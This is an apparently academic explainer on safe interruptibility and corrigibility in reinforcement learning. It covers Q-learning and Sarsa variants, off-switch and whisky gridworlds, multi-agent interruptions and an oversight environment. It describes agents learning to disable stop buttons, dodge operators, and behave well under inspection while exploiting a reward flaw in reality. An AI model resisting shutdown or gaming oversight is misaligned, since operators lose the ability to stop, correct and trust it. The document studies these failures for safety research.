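The penalty is the same in both columns, but the robot learns to disable the signal in the first and to slow down in the second. Raising the penalty to 60 points per stop reduces the value of slowing down to 2 in the first column, because of the mistaken stops, while the detour and the disabled signal keep their values. In the second column, the same increase makes slowing down the best choice by a wide margin. A heavier penalty therefore helps only if operators also step in when the robot takes the detour or disables the signal.

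The robot must also be able to reach an option and find it during training. If the aisle is the only route and the signal is out of reach, the robot learns to slow down in either column. The successful experiments resemble this situation. Kendall and colleagues' car controlled its steering and speed on a single road, but had no control over the driver's brake or emergency stop. Its discount factor of 0.9 also gave a reward 50 decisions ahead only about half a per cent of its full weight, so the car could hardly have learned to plan a route around a distant junction. The robot arm with the peg had similarly few alternatives. These results show that agents can learn to remove the cause of interventions when they have little else to try, but they are weak evidence about agents that can choose their routes or change the settings of their controls.

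Even a very limited agent can stop moving. Kendall and colleagues discouraged this by rewarding speed. In RLIF, an idle robot would get 0 at every step, the highest score available, unless someone intervened because it was idle. People do seem to intervene for that reason. *Q-OIL (2026)* describes a study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to intervene when its progress stalled. Their corrections were noisy, with the human's action better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases. Still, their impatience makes idling a less effective way to avoid interventions. Operators would find it harder to notice a problem with the warehouse robot, because it keeps busy sorting boxes indoors.

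Tampering with the means of interruption is different because a robot that succeeds can escape the penalty as well as the control. Operators can teach a robot to leave the stop signal alone only if they notice the attempt and have another way to stop it. Otherwise, the robot will seem from the records to no longer need interventions, and it will score better on measures such as metres driven per takeover. This is a reason to measure task success separately, as Luo and colleagues and Iavorskaia and colleagues do. But a robot could disable its stop signal and still deliver every box, so engineers also need to test whether the stop still works.

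The case for training on interventions remains strong. It lets people teach tasks for which they can't write a reward, and it can be quick. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions (2025)*, one person trained a simulated car in under 12 minutes. A robot that learned nothing from interventions could keep making the same mistake, and someone would have to keep stopping it. Engineers can reduce the risk of teaching the wrong lesson by keeping the penalty small relative to the task reward, having the robot imitate good corrections, and discarding interventions unrelated to its behavior. They can also keep the stop control out of the robot's reach. They could instead use a learning method that ignores interruptions, but then the task reward, rather than the operator's stops, would have to teach the robot to slow down in the aisle.

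## Safe interruptibility: learning as if interruptions will not recur

A robot whose learning ignores interruptions still has to stop when an operator presses the button, but the stop shouldn't change how it behaves the next day. Orseau and Armstrong made this idea precise by requiring the agent to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. They proved that Q-learning meets this requirement under certain conditions, that Sarsa does not, and that changing one term in Sarsa's update fixes the problem.

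Policy documents use the similar term "interruptibility" for a property of the controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. Safe interruptibility concerns what the agent learns while people use the controls, and a system can have either property without the other.

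### How an interruption takes over

An *interruption scheme* has three parts. The initiation function I takes the agent's history and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent should be interrupted now. It might return 1 when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff, or when a signal arrives from an operator's remote control. The bound θₜ (theta) is the probability that an interruption called for at time t takes effect. The imposed policy σ determines the agent's actions during the interruption.

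The policy that the learner is trying to improve is the *base policy*, π. Together with the scheme, it gives the *interruptible policy*, which chooses action a after history h with probability

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) σ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Suppose the base policy always moves forward, the imposed policy always stands still, and an operator is holding the button down. If θ is 0.9, the robot stands still on nine steps in ten and moves forward on the other.

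Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the chance that the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. θ is therefore part of the agent's design rather than its environment. A small example shows why the proofs need a button that sometimes fails, odd as that design seems.

### The requirement, and an agent that fails it

Imagine that the agent learns under interruptions until time t, when someone disconnects the button for good. The base policy now has full control. If its expected return from that point falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks to nothing as t grows, the interruptions have left no lasting bias. In symbols,

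V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

Here hₜ is the history the agent produced while people were interrupting it, V(π, hₜ) is the expected return from following π after that history without interruptions, and π* is the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The base policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every imposed policy, some sequence of θₜ rising to 1 makes the gap go to zero with probability 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero, which allows occasional lapses.

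This requirement differs from maximising reward. Orseau and Armstrong show the difference with an environment of two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is, while action a gives 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, action a gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives no reward.

Without interruptions, the best policy is to take a every time, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in state 1 and taking b is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8.

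If the operator interrupts the agent in state 2, with θ at least 0.5, the first reward is still 1. The second arrives at most half the time, so it adds at most 0.25 after discounting, and all later rewards together add at most 0.5. The total can't exceed 1.75, and it is lower than that because the operator will interrupt again. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it, and collects 1.8. If someone then disconnected the button, the agent would still collect 1.8 when it could have 2. It would remain 0.2 short indefinitely, so it fails even the weaker version.

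A safely interruptible agent keeps entering state 2. As θ approaches 1, the operator stops the agent there almost every time, and its return falls to at most about 1.5, less than it could get by staying away. The designers accept this loss because they want an agent that does the task as specified and leaves interruptions to them.

### One term in the update

Q-learning gives up that reward because its update values the next state by its largest entry. When the agent takes a in state 1 and arrives in state 2, the update adds half of state 2's largest entry, which is 2, for action a. Taking a in state 1 is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Taking b in state 1 is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent prefers a.

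The interruptions change the training data, since the agent takes b in state 2 far more often than it would have chosen to. But the agent still observes the true result of each forced move, so the entry for b in state 2 settles at its correct value of 1. The update for state 1 uses the entry for a instead, because it is larger. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes this behaviour as "ignorance" because an off-policy agent such as a Q-learner behaves as if it will always act optimally in future, and so disregards the possibility that someone will change its policy.

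Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent takes next. With θ at 0.5, half of those actions are the forced b. Even if Sarsa had the correct values of 2 and 1 for state 2, it would average them to 1.5, and taking a in state 1 would be worth 1.75. Staying put is worth 1.8, so the agent learns to avoid the place where the operator interrupts it.

*Safe Sarsa* changes where the next action in the formula comes from:

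Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · (the Q-value in s′ of an action drawn from the base policy)]

When the operator forces *b* in state 2, the robot carries out *b*, but the algorithm computes its update with an action drawn from the base policy. Once random exploration has faded, that action is nearly always *a*. The table compares the three methods at that stage, with θ = 0.5.

| Method | Value it uses for state 2 | Value of a in state 1 | Value of b in state 1 | Choice in state 1 |
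|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | at most 1.5 | at most 1.75 | 1.8 | b |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | a |

### Why the button must sometimes fail

Suppose the button always works and the operator presses it every time the agent enters state 2. The agent never takes action a there, so the Q-value of a in state 2 stays at its starting value, say zero. The Q-value of b rises to 0.9 at most, and taking a in state 1 appears to be worth no more than 1.45. The Q-learner now prefers to stay in state 1, as Sarsa does. Q-learning can disregard an interruption only if the agent has sometimes acted without being interrupted.

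Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ approach 1 slowly, while the rate of random exploration ε falls to zero. One of their schedules depends on n, the number of times the agent has visited a state:

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. A random action that nobody interrupts then has a probability of at least a constant times 1/n on each visit. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If both factors shrank much faster, the sum would be finite and the agent might stop trying some action for ever.

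With c′ = 1, pressing the button works 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99 per cent after 10,000. The alternative schedule, θ = 1 − c′/log t, reaches about 93 per cent after a million steps. The button is therefore least reliable early in training, when the agent is most likely to need stopping. With c′ = 0.01, the button works 99 per cent of the time from the first visit, but uninterrupted exploration becomes 100 times rarer. The Singapore Consensus calls for operators to be able to stop an agent "at any point", which neither value of c′ allows.

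Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, object that engineers would have to find a slow enough schedule by experiment. This is a little unfair because the result gives explicit formulas, but they leave the constants open and don't show how long learning will take. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also describes the random mechanism as a significant constraint on training. Langlois and Everitt, who consider changes to an agent's actions in general, warn that the base policy's occasional random moves may not be enough to explore everything.

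Orseau and Armstrong asked whether θ could rise faster. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) found in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it can if the base policy never gives any action a probability of exactly 0 or 1, even in the limit. In that case, θ = 1 − c′/n rises slowly enough. With a constant close to 1, the button then works about 99 per cent of the time after 100 visits, instead of 90 per cent. But the agent has to keep making some random moves for ever, so it never quite follows the best policy.

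Åslund and colleagues also want those random moves because they can free an agent that gets stuck after misperceiving its state. The original theorems assume that the agent perceives its state correctly and, as Åslund and colleagues read them, that operators can interrupt it anywhere. In one of their examples, operators can interrupt the agent in one state but not in another, and a false observation makes the second look like the first. An agent that has stopped exploring repeats the action that was right in the first state and gets stuck, with a very negative return. Random moves can also be dangerous, so Åslund and colleagues add rules that make actions with very low values rare or impossible.

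A simple way to avoid most of these difficulties is to train the agent without interruptions until it has found the best policy, freeze it, and then attach the button. Orseau and Armstrong point out that the result is safely interruptible whatever the learning method. The difficulties arise with agents that keep learning while people use them.

### A planner with no place for the button

Tables of values work only in small, well-behaved environments, so Orseau and Armstrong also studied an idealised agent that can in principle handle any deterministic environment a computer program could describe. They did not use AIXI because its optimality is defined relative to its prior beliefs, and without extra exploration it may never approach the best policy for the true environment.

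"Safely Interruptible Agents" adapts an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that no real machine could run. The agent keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments in a fixed order, finds the first that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that environment. It occasionally explores by acting at random for a stretch of steps, and these stretches get longer over time.

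Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often. In the original design, a stretch of exploration starts at time t with probability 1/t, which would limit θ to rising as 1 − 1/log(log t), reaching about 62 per cent after a million steps. Raising that probability to roughly 1/√t lets θ rise as 1 − 1/log t, reaching about 93 per cent in the same number of steps. They also stopped the agent from switching models between explorations, mainly to simplify the proof. The modified agent is safely interruptible in the weaker, averaged sense.

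The proof starts from the assumption that the agent has settled on a wrong model that lowers its reward. Some finite sequence of actions would then expose the error. Because θ stays below 1, long enough stretches of uninterrupted exploration keep occurring, and eventually one of them follows that sequence by chance and the agent drops the model. Meanwhile, exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time, so the average loss goes to zero.

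This agent plans far ahead, but it assumes that its chosen actions will be carried out. An override changes the agent's actions, and the models on its list describe only how the world responds to actions. The agent therefore finds no benefit in disabling the button, even if it can predict that a person will press it. The result does not cover a planner that also models its own control software and can predict that a press will replace its later choices.

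### What the guarantee depends on

The discussion so far has treated interruption as an override, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) identifies as the key to the approach. In the off-switch warehouse, the freeze was instead an event in the environment, so no choice of θ would have kept the Q-learner from learning to press the button.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the approach requires states that include neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. The claim about the signal seems too strong, since Åslund and colleagues represent an interruptible state as a pair of states that differ only in whether the signal has arrived, and Q-learning still passes their test. The objection is stronger when the agent is part of the world it models, as a robot would be if it could examine and rewrite its own software.

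*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related impossibility result that depends on the same distinction. It uses a standard list of five conditions for accepting correction: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause it, build the same property into any new agents it creates, and otherwise pursue its task. If an agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward signal, no choice of signal makes it meet all five across a broad class of environments. In the paper, shutdown is a transition to a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. The result doesn't apply to a Q-learner under overrides, because the learner doesn't maximise the reward it actually receives. In the two-state example, it gets at most about 1.5 when 1.8 is available.

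Orseau and Armstrong assume that the task reward is correct, so their approach discards anything a stop could teach the agent about its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses that information. It studies a robot that knows its estimate of what people want may be wrong. The robot can treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad, so its best policy may be to allow the shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this result is conditional, because a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

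*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) takes the opposite approach and penalises interventions. If the agent always has an action that avoids intervention, every optimal policy then avoids it. Orseau and Armstrong would count this as a failure, since the agent has learned to avoid interruption. Which design is better depends on whether the designers trust the reward or the interventions more.

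The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a table with a separate entry for every action in every state. The proofs therefore don't cover neural networks, which use the same weights to estimate values for many states. If interruptions keep pushing a robot into one corner of a building, a network will train mostly on that corner, and its estimates for the rest of the building may become less accurate.

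Even for tabular learners, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training and doesn't bound the bias at any finite time. *The Veto Variable* therefore calls it asymptotic and specific to certain algorithms, not a general property of deployed agents. A robot trained for a million steps may still avoid the operator, and the theorem gives no way to tell whether another million would remove the bias.

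Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm has a simple repair like Safe Sarsa's, and they named policy-search methods, such as REINFORCE, as a doubtful case. Langlois and Everitt later showed that methods that test whole policies and keep the ones with the highest return take interruptions into account. These methods have no separate next-action term that an engineer could replace.

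### When one learner's interruption teaches another

A learner that would be safe by itself can pick up a bias from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never touches the controls. Both cars are rewarded for travelling fast and receive a small penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the penalty reduces its reward less than the delays did. Adam's controls still work, but he can't safely use them if there is snow on the road.

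The original definition compares the agent with the best policy for its environment. It doesn't carry over to several learners, because the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and their policies may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* in terms of single updates. Every agent must keep trying every action while θ approaches 1, and the probability of each possible new value, given the current values, the state and the action, must not depend on θ.

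The results depend on what each learner records. *Joint action learners* store a value for every combination of all the agents' actions. If an interruption forces Adam's car to brake, Bob's car records the outcome under "Adam brakes", so interruptions affect only how often it updates that entry. Q-learning passes the test with joint action learners but fails it with *independent learners*, which store values for their own actions only.

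A game with two agents shows why. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose the second agent already prefers 1 and chooses at random 20 per cent of the time. Without interruptions, it chooses 0 in 10 per cent of rounds, so the first agent is rewarded 10 per cent of the time when it chooses 0. With θ at 0.9, this falls to 1 per cent. The first agent can't see the second agent's interruptions, but they cause it to lower its value for 0.

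The remedy is to signal every learner when any of them is interrupted and to leave that step out of the training data. Deleting data carries the same risk of bias here as it did with the overloaded warehouse robot. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, which Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives a numerical example. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent chooses between an option worth 0.45 and a gamble worth 0.3. Operators interrupt whenever the gamble goes badly, and engineers delete those episodes. Only the good outcomes remain, so the gamble appears to be worth 0.6. The agent then chooses the gamble, and operators have to interrupt more often.

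El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because in their model an interruption depends on the state and not on the step's outcome. Deleting interrupted steps then removes good and bad outcomes in proportion to how often they occur. Most operators, however, would presumably wait to see whether something goes wrong before stopping the machine. That breaks the condition if the log marks the step that went wrong as the interrupted one.

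Exploration also gets harder with more agents, because the proof relies on steps when every agent explores and none is interrupted. With ε at 0.1 and θ at 0.9, that happens on one step in 100 for a single agent and one in 10,000 for two. El Mhamdi and colleagues call their schedules really slow, but note that the schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step. They leave the case of neural networks unresolved, and suggest that replaying more of the experience collected long after any interruption might help.

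The signal would be hard to provide in a large system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that stopping one agent in a network is not enough, because it may have passed parts of its work to others. Overseers would have to track all of those sub-processes and would need a safe way to restart the work if the interruption proved unnecessary.

### Letting the episode continue in simulation

Restarting is the hard part of Riedl and Harrison's proposed design. In their gridworld, an agent earns 10 points for each step it spends in a goal cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere, over trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated person walks around and can press a button that moves the agent away from the goal by remote control. If nobody uses the button, the agent reaches the goal in three steps and scores 9,967. If the person starts using it only after training, the score falls to 5,655 and the agent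 does nothing to stop it. If the person uses it during training, the agent learns to take a detour to disable the button first and scores 9,945, only 22 points less than when nobody uses it.

Two features of the setup probably explain why Orseau and Armstrong's theorem didn't apply to this agent, even though it was a Q-learner. The button always worked, so the agent could learn little about what it would have earned by staying at the goal during an interruption. And if the training record doesn't list the remote-controlled moves as actions, they look like something the environment did.

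Riedl and Harrison consider some simpler remedies. Hiding the button doesn't help, because an agent can learn that locking a door leads to longer trials even if it never observes the button. Rewarding the agent for each interruption requires exactly the right amount, because too small a reward changes nothing and too large a reward gives the agent an incentive to be interrupted.

In one design, pressing the interrupt button switches the agent's sensors and controls to a simulated copy of its surroundings. The agent continues the task there and collects simulated reward while a person moves the real robot. This resembles bootstrapping at a time limit, except that simulated experience replaces the estimate of future reward.

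When the person releases the button, the real robot may be far from its task, and the learner would lose reward on the way back. The system therefore makes a copy of the learner. The copy controls the real robot with a fixed policy and does not learn, while the learner continues in the simulation. Once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the learner has observed, the system deletes the copy and reconnects the learner to the real world. With this method, the learner recorded the full 9,967 points, although the robot spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back.

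The return phase mattered. Without it, the agent scored 9,758 and never disabled the button in 10,000 trials. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being away from the goal, the same version disabled it every time, while the full method did not.

They offer no proof, and a gridworld is very easy to simulate. On a real robot, the agent must not be able to tell the simulation from the world. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, to seek it. The fixed policy also has to be good enough to bring the robot back. An agent that can inspect and change its own circuits or code could undo the arrangement.

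### Interruptions on a timetable

Orseau and Armstrong say little about interruptions that a robot can know about in advance. Suppose the operators shut it down every night at 2 am for an hour, or tell it beforehand when they will stop it. They want it to prepare without resisting, for example by putting down its load and not starting a long job at 1:55. A learner that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again will start the job. Running a simulation during the hour doesn't help, because the learner sees no loss that it could have reduced by preparing.

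To prepare for a scheduled interruption, an agent has to take into account when it will be stopped and what it will lose. It could use the same information to learn that preventing the interruption would earn it more reward. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution, since their own method works by keeping that information out of the agent's decisions.

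## Why some learning algorithms disable the off switch and others do not

In 2017 Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learners in the off-switch warehouse. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to take a detour and press the button that disabled the interruption mechanism. Rainbow, an enhanced form of deep Q-learning, went straight into the corridor and ignored the interruptions. Each used a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for 1 million steps.

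Leike and colleagues ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mostly because A2C's policy sometimes became nearly fixed too early in training. "Worst" probably means lowest reward, in which case this removed runs where A2C failed to find a good route. The averages therefore show what each algorithm learns when training goes well, but are little help in estimating how often that happens.

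Rainbow's result also depended on whether its log recorded the move it proposed or the move that was executed. If the environment itself holds the agent in place, a Q-learner learns to press the button. In Leike and colleagues' software, however, the interruption overrides the agent's action. When the agent on the tile proposes "left", the mechanism replaces that move with "up", and the agent stays where it is, presumably because a wall blocks the way. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code slightly so that it learned from "up" instead of "left".

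When the log records the move the agent actually made, the entry for "left" on the interruption tile changes only when the agent moves left. The agent then reaches the goal, so with an 8-step direct route the entry settles at 44.6, however often the override has held the agent on that tile. The direct route therefore keeps a higher value than the button route. If the log recorded the proposed move instead, the entry would also be updated each time the agent chose "left" and was held in place. This would happen often enough to push the direct route's value below zero. Whether a Q-learner disables its off switch can thus depend on one field in the training data.

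Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between Rainbow and A2C to the source of the experience each learns from, since Rainbow is off-policy and A2C is on-policy. This explanation fits those two algorithms, but Langlois and Everitt found that some on-policy algorithms disable the switch and others don't.

### A rule that changes actions

Researchers usually describe a learner's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor. The description assumes that the agent carries out whatever its policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption by adding one function:

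P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The result is a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The *virtual policy* is the policy the learner stores, and the *empirical policy* is the behaviour after the modification. If the virtual policy is always to go left on the warehouse tile and the override applies half the time, the empirical policy is to go left half the time and up the other half.

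Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are one such function. Others are a constraint that rules out dangerous actions and a worn motor that doesn't always respond. Engineers also modify actions unintentionally when they compress a policy to fit a small chip, because compression introduces rounding errors.

Because the function takes the whole policy as its input, it is more general than a stop button. A supervisor could check how the agent would behave in some other situation, or examine the activity inside its network, before allowing it to act. Whether the agent may act freely in one state would then depend on what its policy does in another.

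### Four objectives that agree until someone intervenes

Each learning algorithm has an objective, meaning a condition that its final policy satisfies if training succeeds. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the objectives below all lead to an optimal policy. They can lead to different policies when the executed action can differ from the chosen one.

Under *reward maximisation*, the learner looks for the policy that earns the highest return with all the overrides in force. Evolution strategies do this by running many slightly different policies, measuring each one's total return and shifting towards those that did well. They use no information beyond each policy's total return.

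*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (the expected value of the largest Q-value in the next state)

P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so no way of modifying actions changes its solution. Langlois and Everitt count this among their more significant results, although it is very simple to prove.

Sarsa and related methods replace the largest Q-value with the Q-value of the next action. An override makes "the next action" ambiguous, because the action the agent executes may differ from the one its policy selects. The *virtual policy value* uses an action drawn from the stored policy. Safe Sarsa does this, and Langlois and Everitt call it Virtual Sarsa. The *empirical policy value* uses the action the agent executed, and they call the algorithm based on it Empirical Sarsa.

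The table shows the four objectives applied to the warehouse, with a discount factor of 0.99 and no remaining exploration. The evolution strategy stores no value for the tile, so its figures are average discounted returns over episodes of at most 100 steps.

| Objective | Algorithm | Value of being on the tile | Direct route | Button route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | 44.6 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
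| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | 44.6 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | −27.7 | −30.6 | 33.4 |
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategy | none | −12.3 | 33.4 |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because its next action comes from the policy it is currently following, yet it reaches the same answer as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are also on-policy, but for both of them pressing the button is the better choice. The algorithms differ in whether the quantity they estimate includes the effect of overrides.

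Empirical Sarsa's values account for overrides from the next state onwards, but it chooses its current action as if that action could not be overridden. As a result, its objective sometimes has no solution. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 might be able to gain 2 points and stop, lose 2 points and stop, or gain 1 point and choose again. An override replaces the "choose again" action with the losing one, but only if the policy picks "choose again" with certainty.

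While the policy takes the 2 points, choosing again is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it looks better. Once the policy always chooses again, the override applies and choosing again is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The policy then returns to taking the 2 points, the override lapses, and the cycle repeats. Mixing the two options doesn't stop the cycle, because choosing again stays better until the policy picks it every time. Langlois and Everitt prove that Empirical Sarsa converges if a solution exists and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

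### Response incentives

The word "incentive" has an exact meaning in this work, taken from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Agent Incentives*, uses *causal influence diagrams* to work out what an objective encourages. Each node in a diagram represents a quantity, and arrows run from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities that the decision-maker tries to increase, and the rest describe the situation.

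The arrows stand for the effects of changing something from outside. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with a farmer and a lawn sprinkler. The farmer can learn about the season from observing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, because its use depends on the time of year, but not from turning it on for ten minutes.

A policy *responds* to a quantity if some outside change to that quantity would alter the decision when all chance events are held the same. The quantity has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Gender carries no information about grades in the example, so an optimal policy can ignore it and there is no response incentive on it. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school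 affects grades, so a response incentive on race is possible even though race is not an input to the model.

Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want a system to have a response incentive for its shutdown button, so that it stops when someone presses it. The warehouse agent's detour, however, is a response to the rule by which people interrupt it.

Langlois and Everitt give that rule, P_A, its own node in the diagram, with arrows to the policy and to every executed action. The arrow to the policy means that the same algorithm may produce a different policy if it is trained under a different rule. It doesn't mean that the agent can observe the rule.

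For a response incentive to arise here, two paths must lead from the rule to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. The point where they meet separates the two adversarial incentives described earlier:

- If they meet at the executed action, before the path through the policy has reached any state, the diagram allows the policy incentive, to counter the override on the current move.
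- If they meet after that path has passed through a state, the diagram allows the state incentive, to reach a state in which overrides cost less.

Reward maximisation allows both incentives. The empirical policy value allows only the state incentive, because it treats the current action as safe from modification. Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value allow neither, because they apply to a problem in which the rule has no arrow to the executed actions, even though the agent's training environment has that arrow.

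A diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The warehouse has the same diagram whether operators stop the agent on half its trips or on one in a hundred. At one in a hundred, the agent loses more by taking the detour than it gains by avoiding stops.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Discovering Agents* that one published diagram of a content recommendation system supports opposite conclusions depending on how engineers built the part that predicts clicks. They name Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications this puts in question. They propose drawing the rules behind each quantity as separate nodes, and trusting the usual analysis only if no rule other than the agent's own depends on another rule. Operators who revise their policy on interruptions after watching the trained robot would presumably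 break that condition.

They also redraw the override diagram, because the original could suggest that the agent sees the modification before it acts. In their version the agent sees only the state. Neither point affects Langlois and Everitt's main results, which follow from the equations.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on the off-switch gridworld with one structural change. An interruption now moves the agent into an extra cell and holds it there, so the agent's position shows whether someone has stopped it. The three value-based learners used tables, while the evolution strategy adjusted a number for each action in each state.

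Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. The appendix reports that, for each algorithm, the final policies of all the runs behaved the same way. The plots average 15 runs per algorithm, although the appendix mentions 10. The paper gives the length of training as 100 million steps in one place and 10 million in another.

Near the end of training, however, Virtual Sarsa's average probability of disabling the switch went up. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate of 0.1, which made individual runs swing between the two strategies. They fixed the rate because, with the shrinking rate used in their proofs, the loss from a permanent freeze took far too long to affect the learned values of earlier moves. Their explanation is plausible, but the fixed rate also means that the guarantee didn't cover the experiment,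 and it wouldn't cover a system whose engineer fixed the rate for the same practical reason.

In the second test, also from Leike and colleagues, the opposite behaviour counts as correct. In the *whisky and gold* gridworld, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it mostly moves at random and takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

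Leike and colleagues compared two versions of Rainbow. The ordinary version drank the whisky, while a version with Sarsa's update learned to avoid it. They also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that updates on the rewards from several steps, because an agent that used three steps quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those rewards include the results of the agent's random moves, so the estimate partly reflects the modification. The same feature might well have made Rainbow less indifferent to its off switch.

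Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid and biased the drunken moves away from the gold, since random moves do less harm when the gold is close. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
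| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both right, for the same reason in each row: an algorithm that accounts for damage to the agent's control will also account for the operator's interruptions. Q-learning ignores both. It values the state after the whisky as though the agent could still follow the best route from there to the gold, so it treats the drink as 5 extra points with no drawback.

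The designer can sometimes make Q-learning treat drunkenness and interruption differently by choosing which move to log. If the log records the move the policy proposed on a drunken step, the stumbling becomes part of how the world responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. Q-learning ignores an interruption if the log records the move the agent executed. This works only when the change to the agent's move depends solely on what the policy does in the current state. It also requires the engineers to know, each time a robot arm fails to lift, whether an operator blocked it or a motor slipped.

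### Passing an inspection

Langlois and Everitt built a third environment, Simulation-Oversight, for the case where a supervisor inspects the policy. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but on 10 per cent of attempts it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3.

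Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the simulation's flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

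| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
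| What the supervisor wants | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did worst, and they kept running into the supervisor without changing their behavior. Both started with the honest policy only because of the order in which the software broke ties, and training lowered their actual reward. Empirical Sarsa followed the state incentive. It learned that entering the real task leads to an abort, so it stayed in the simulation, where nobody checks.

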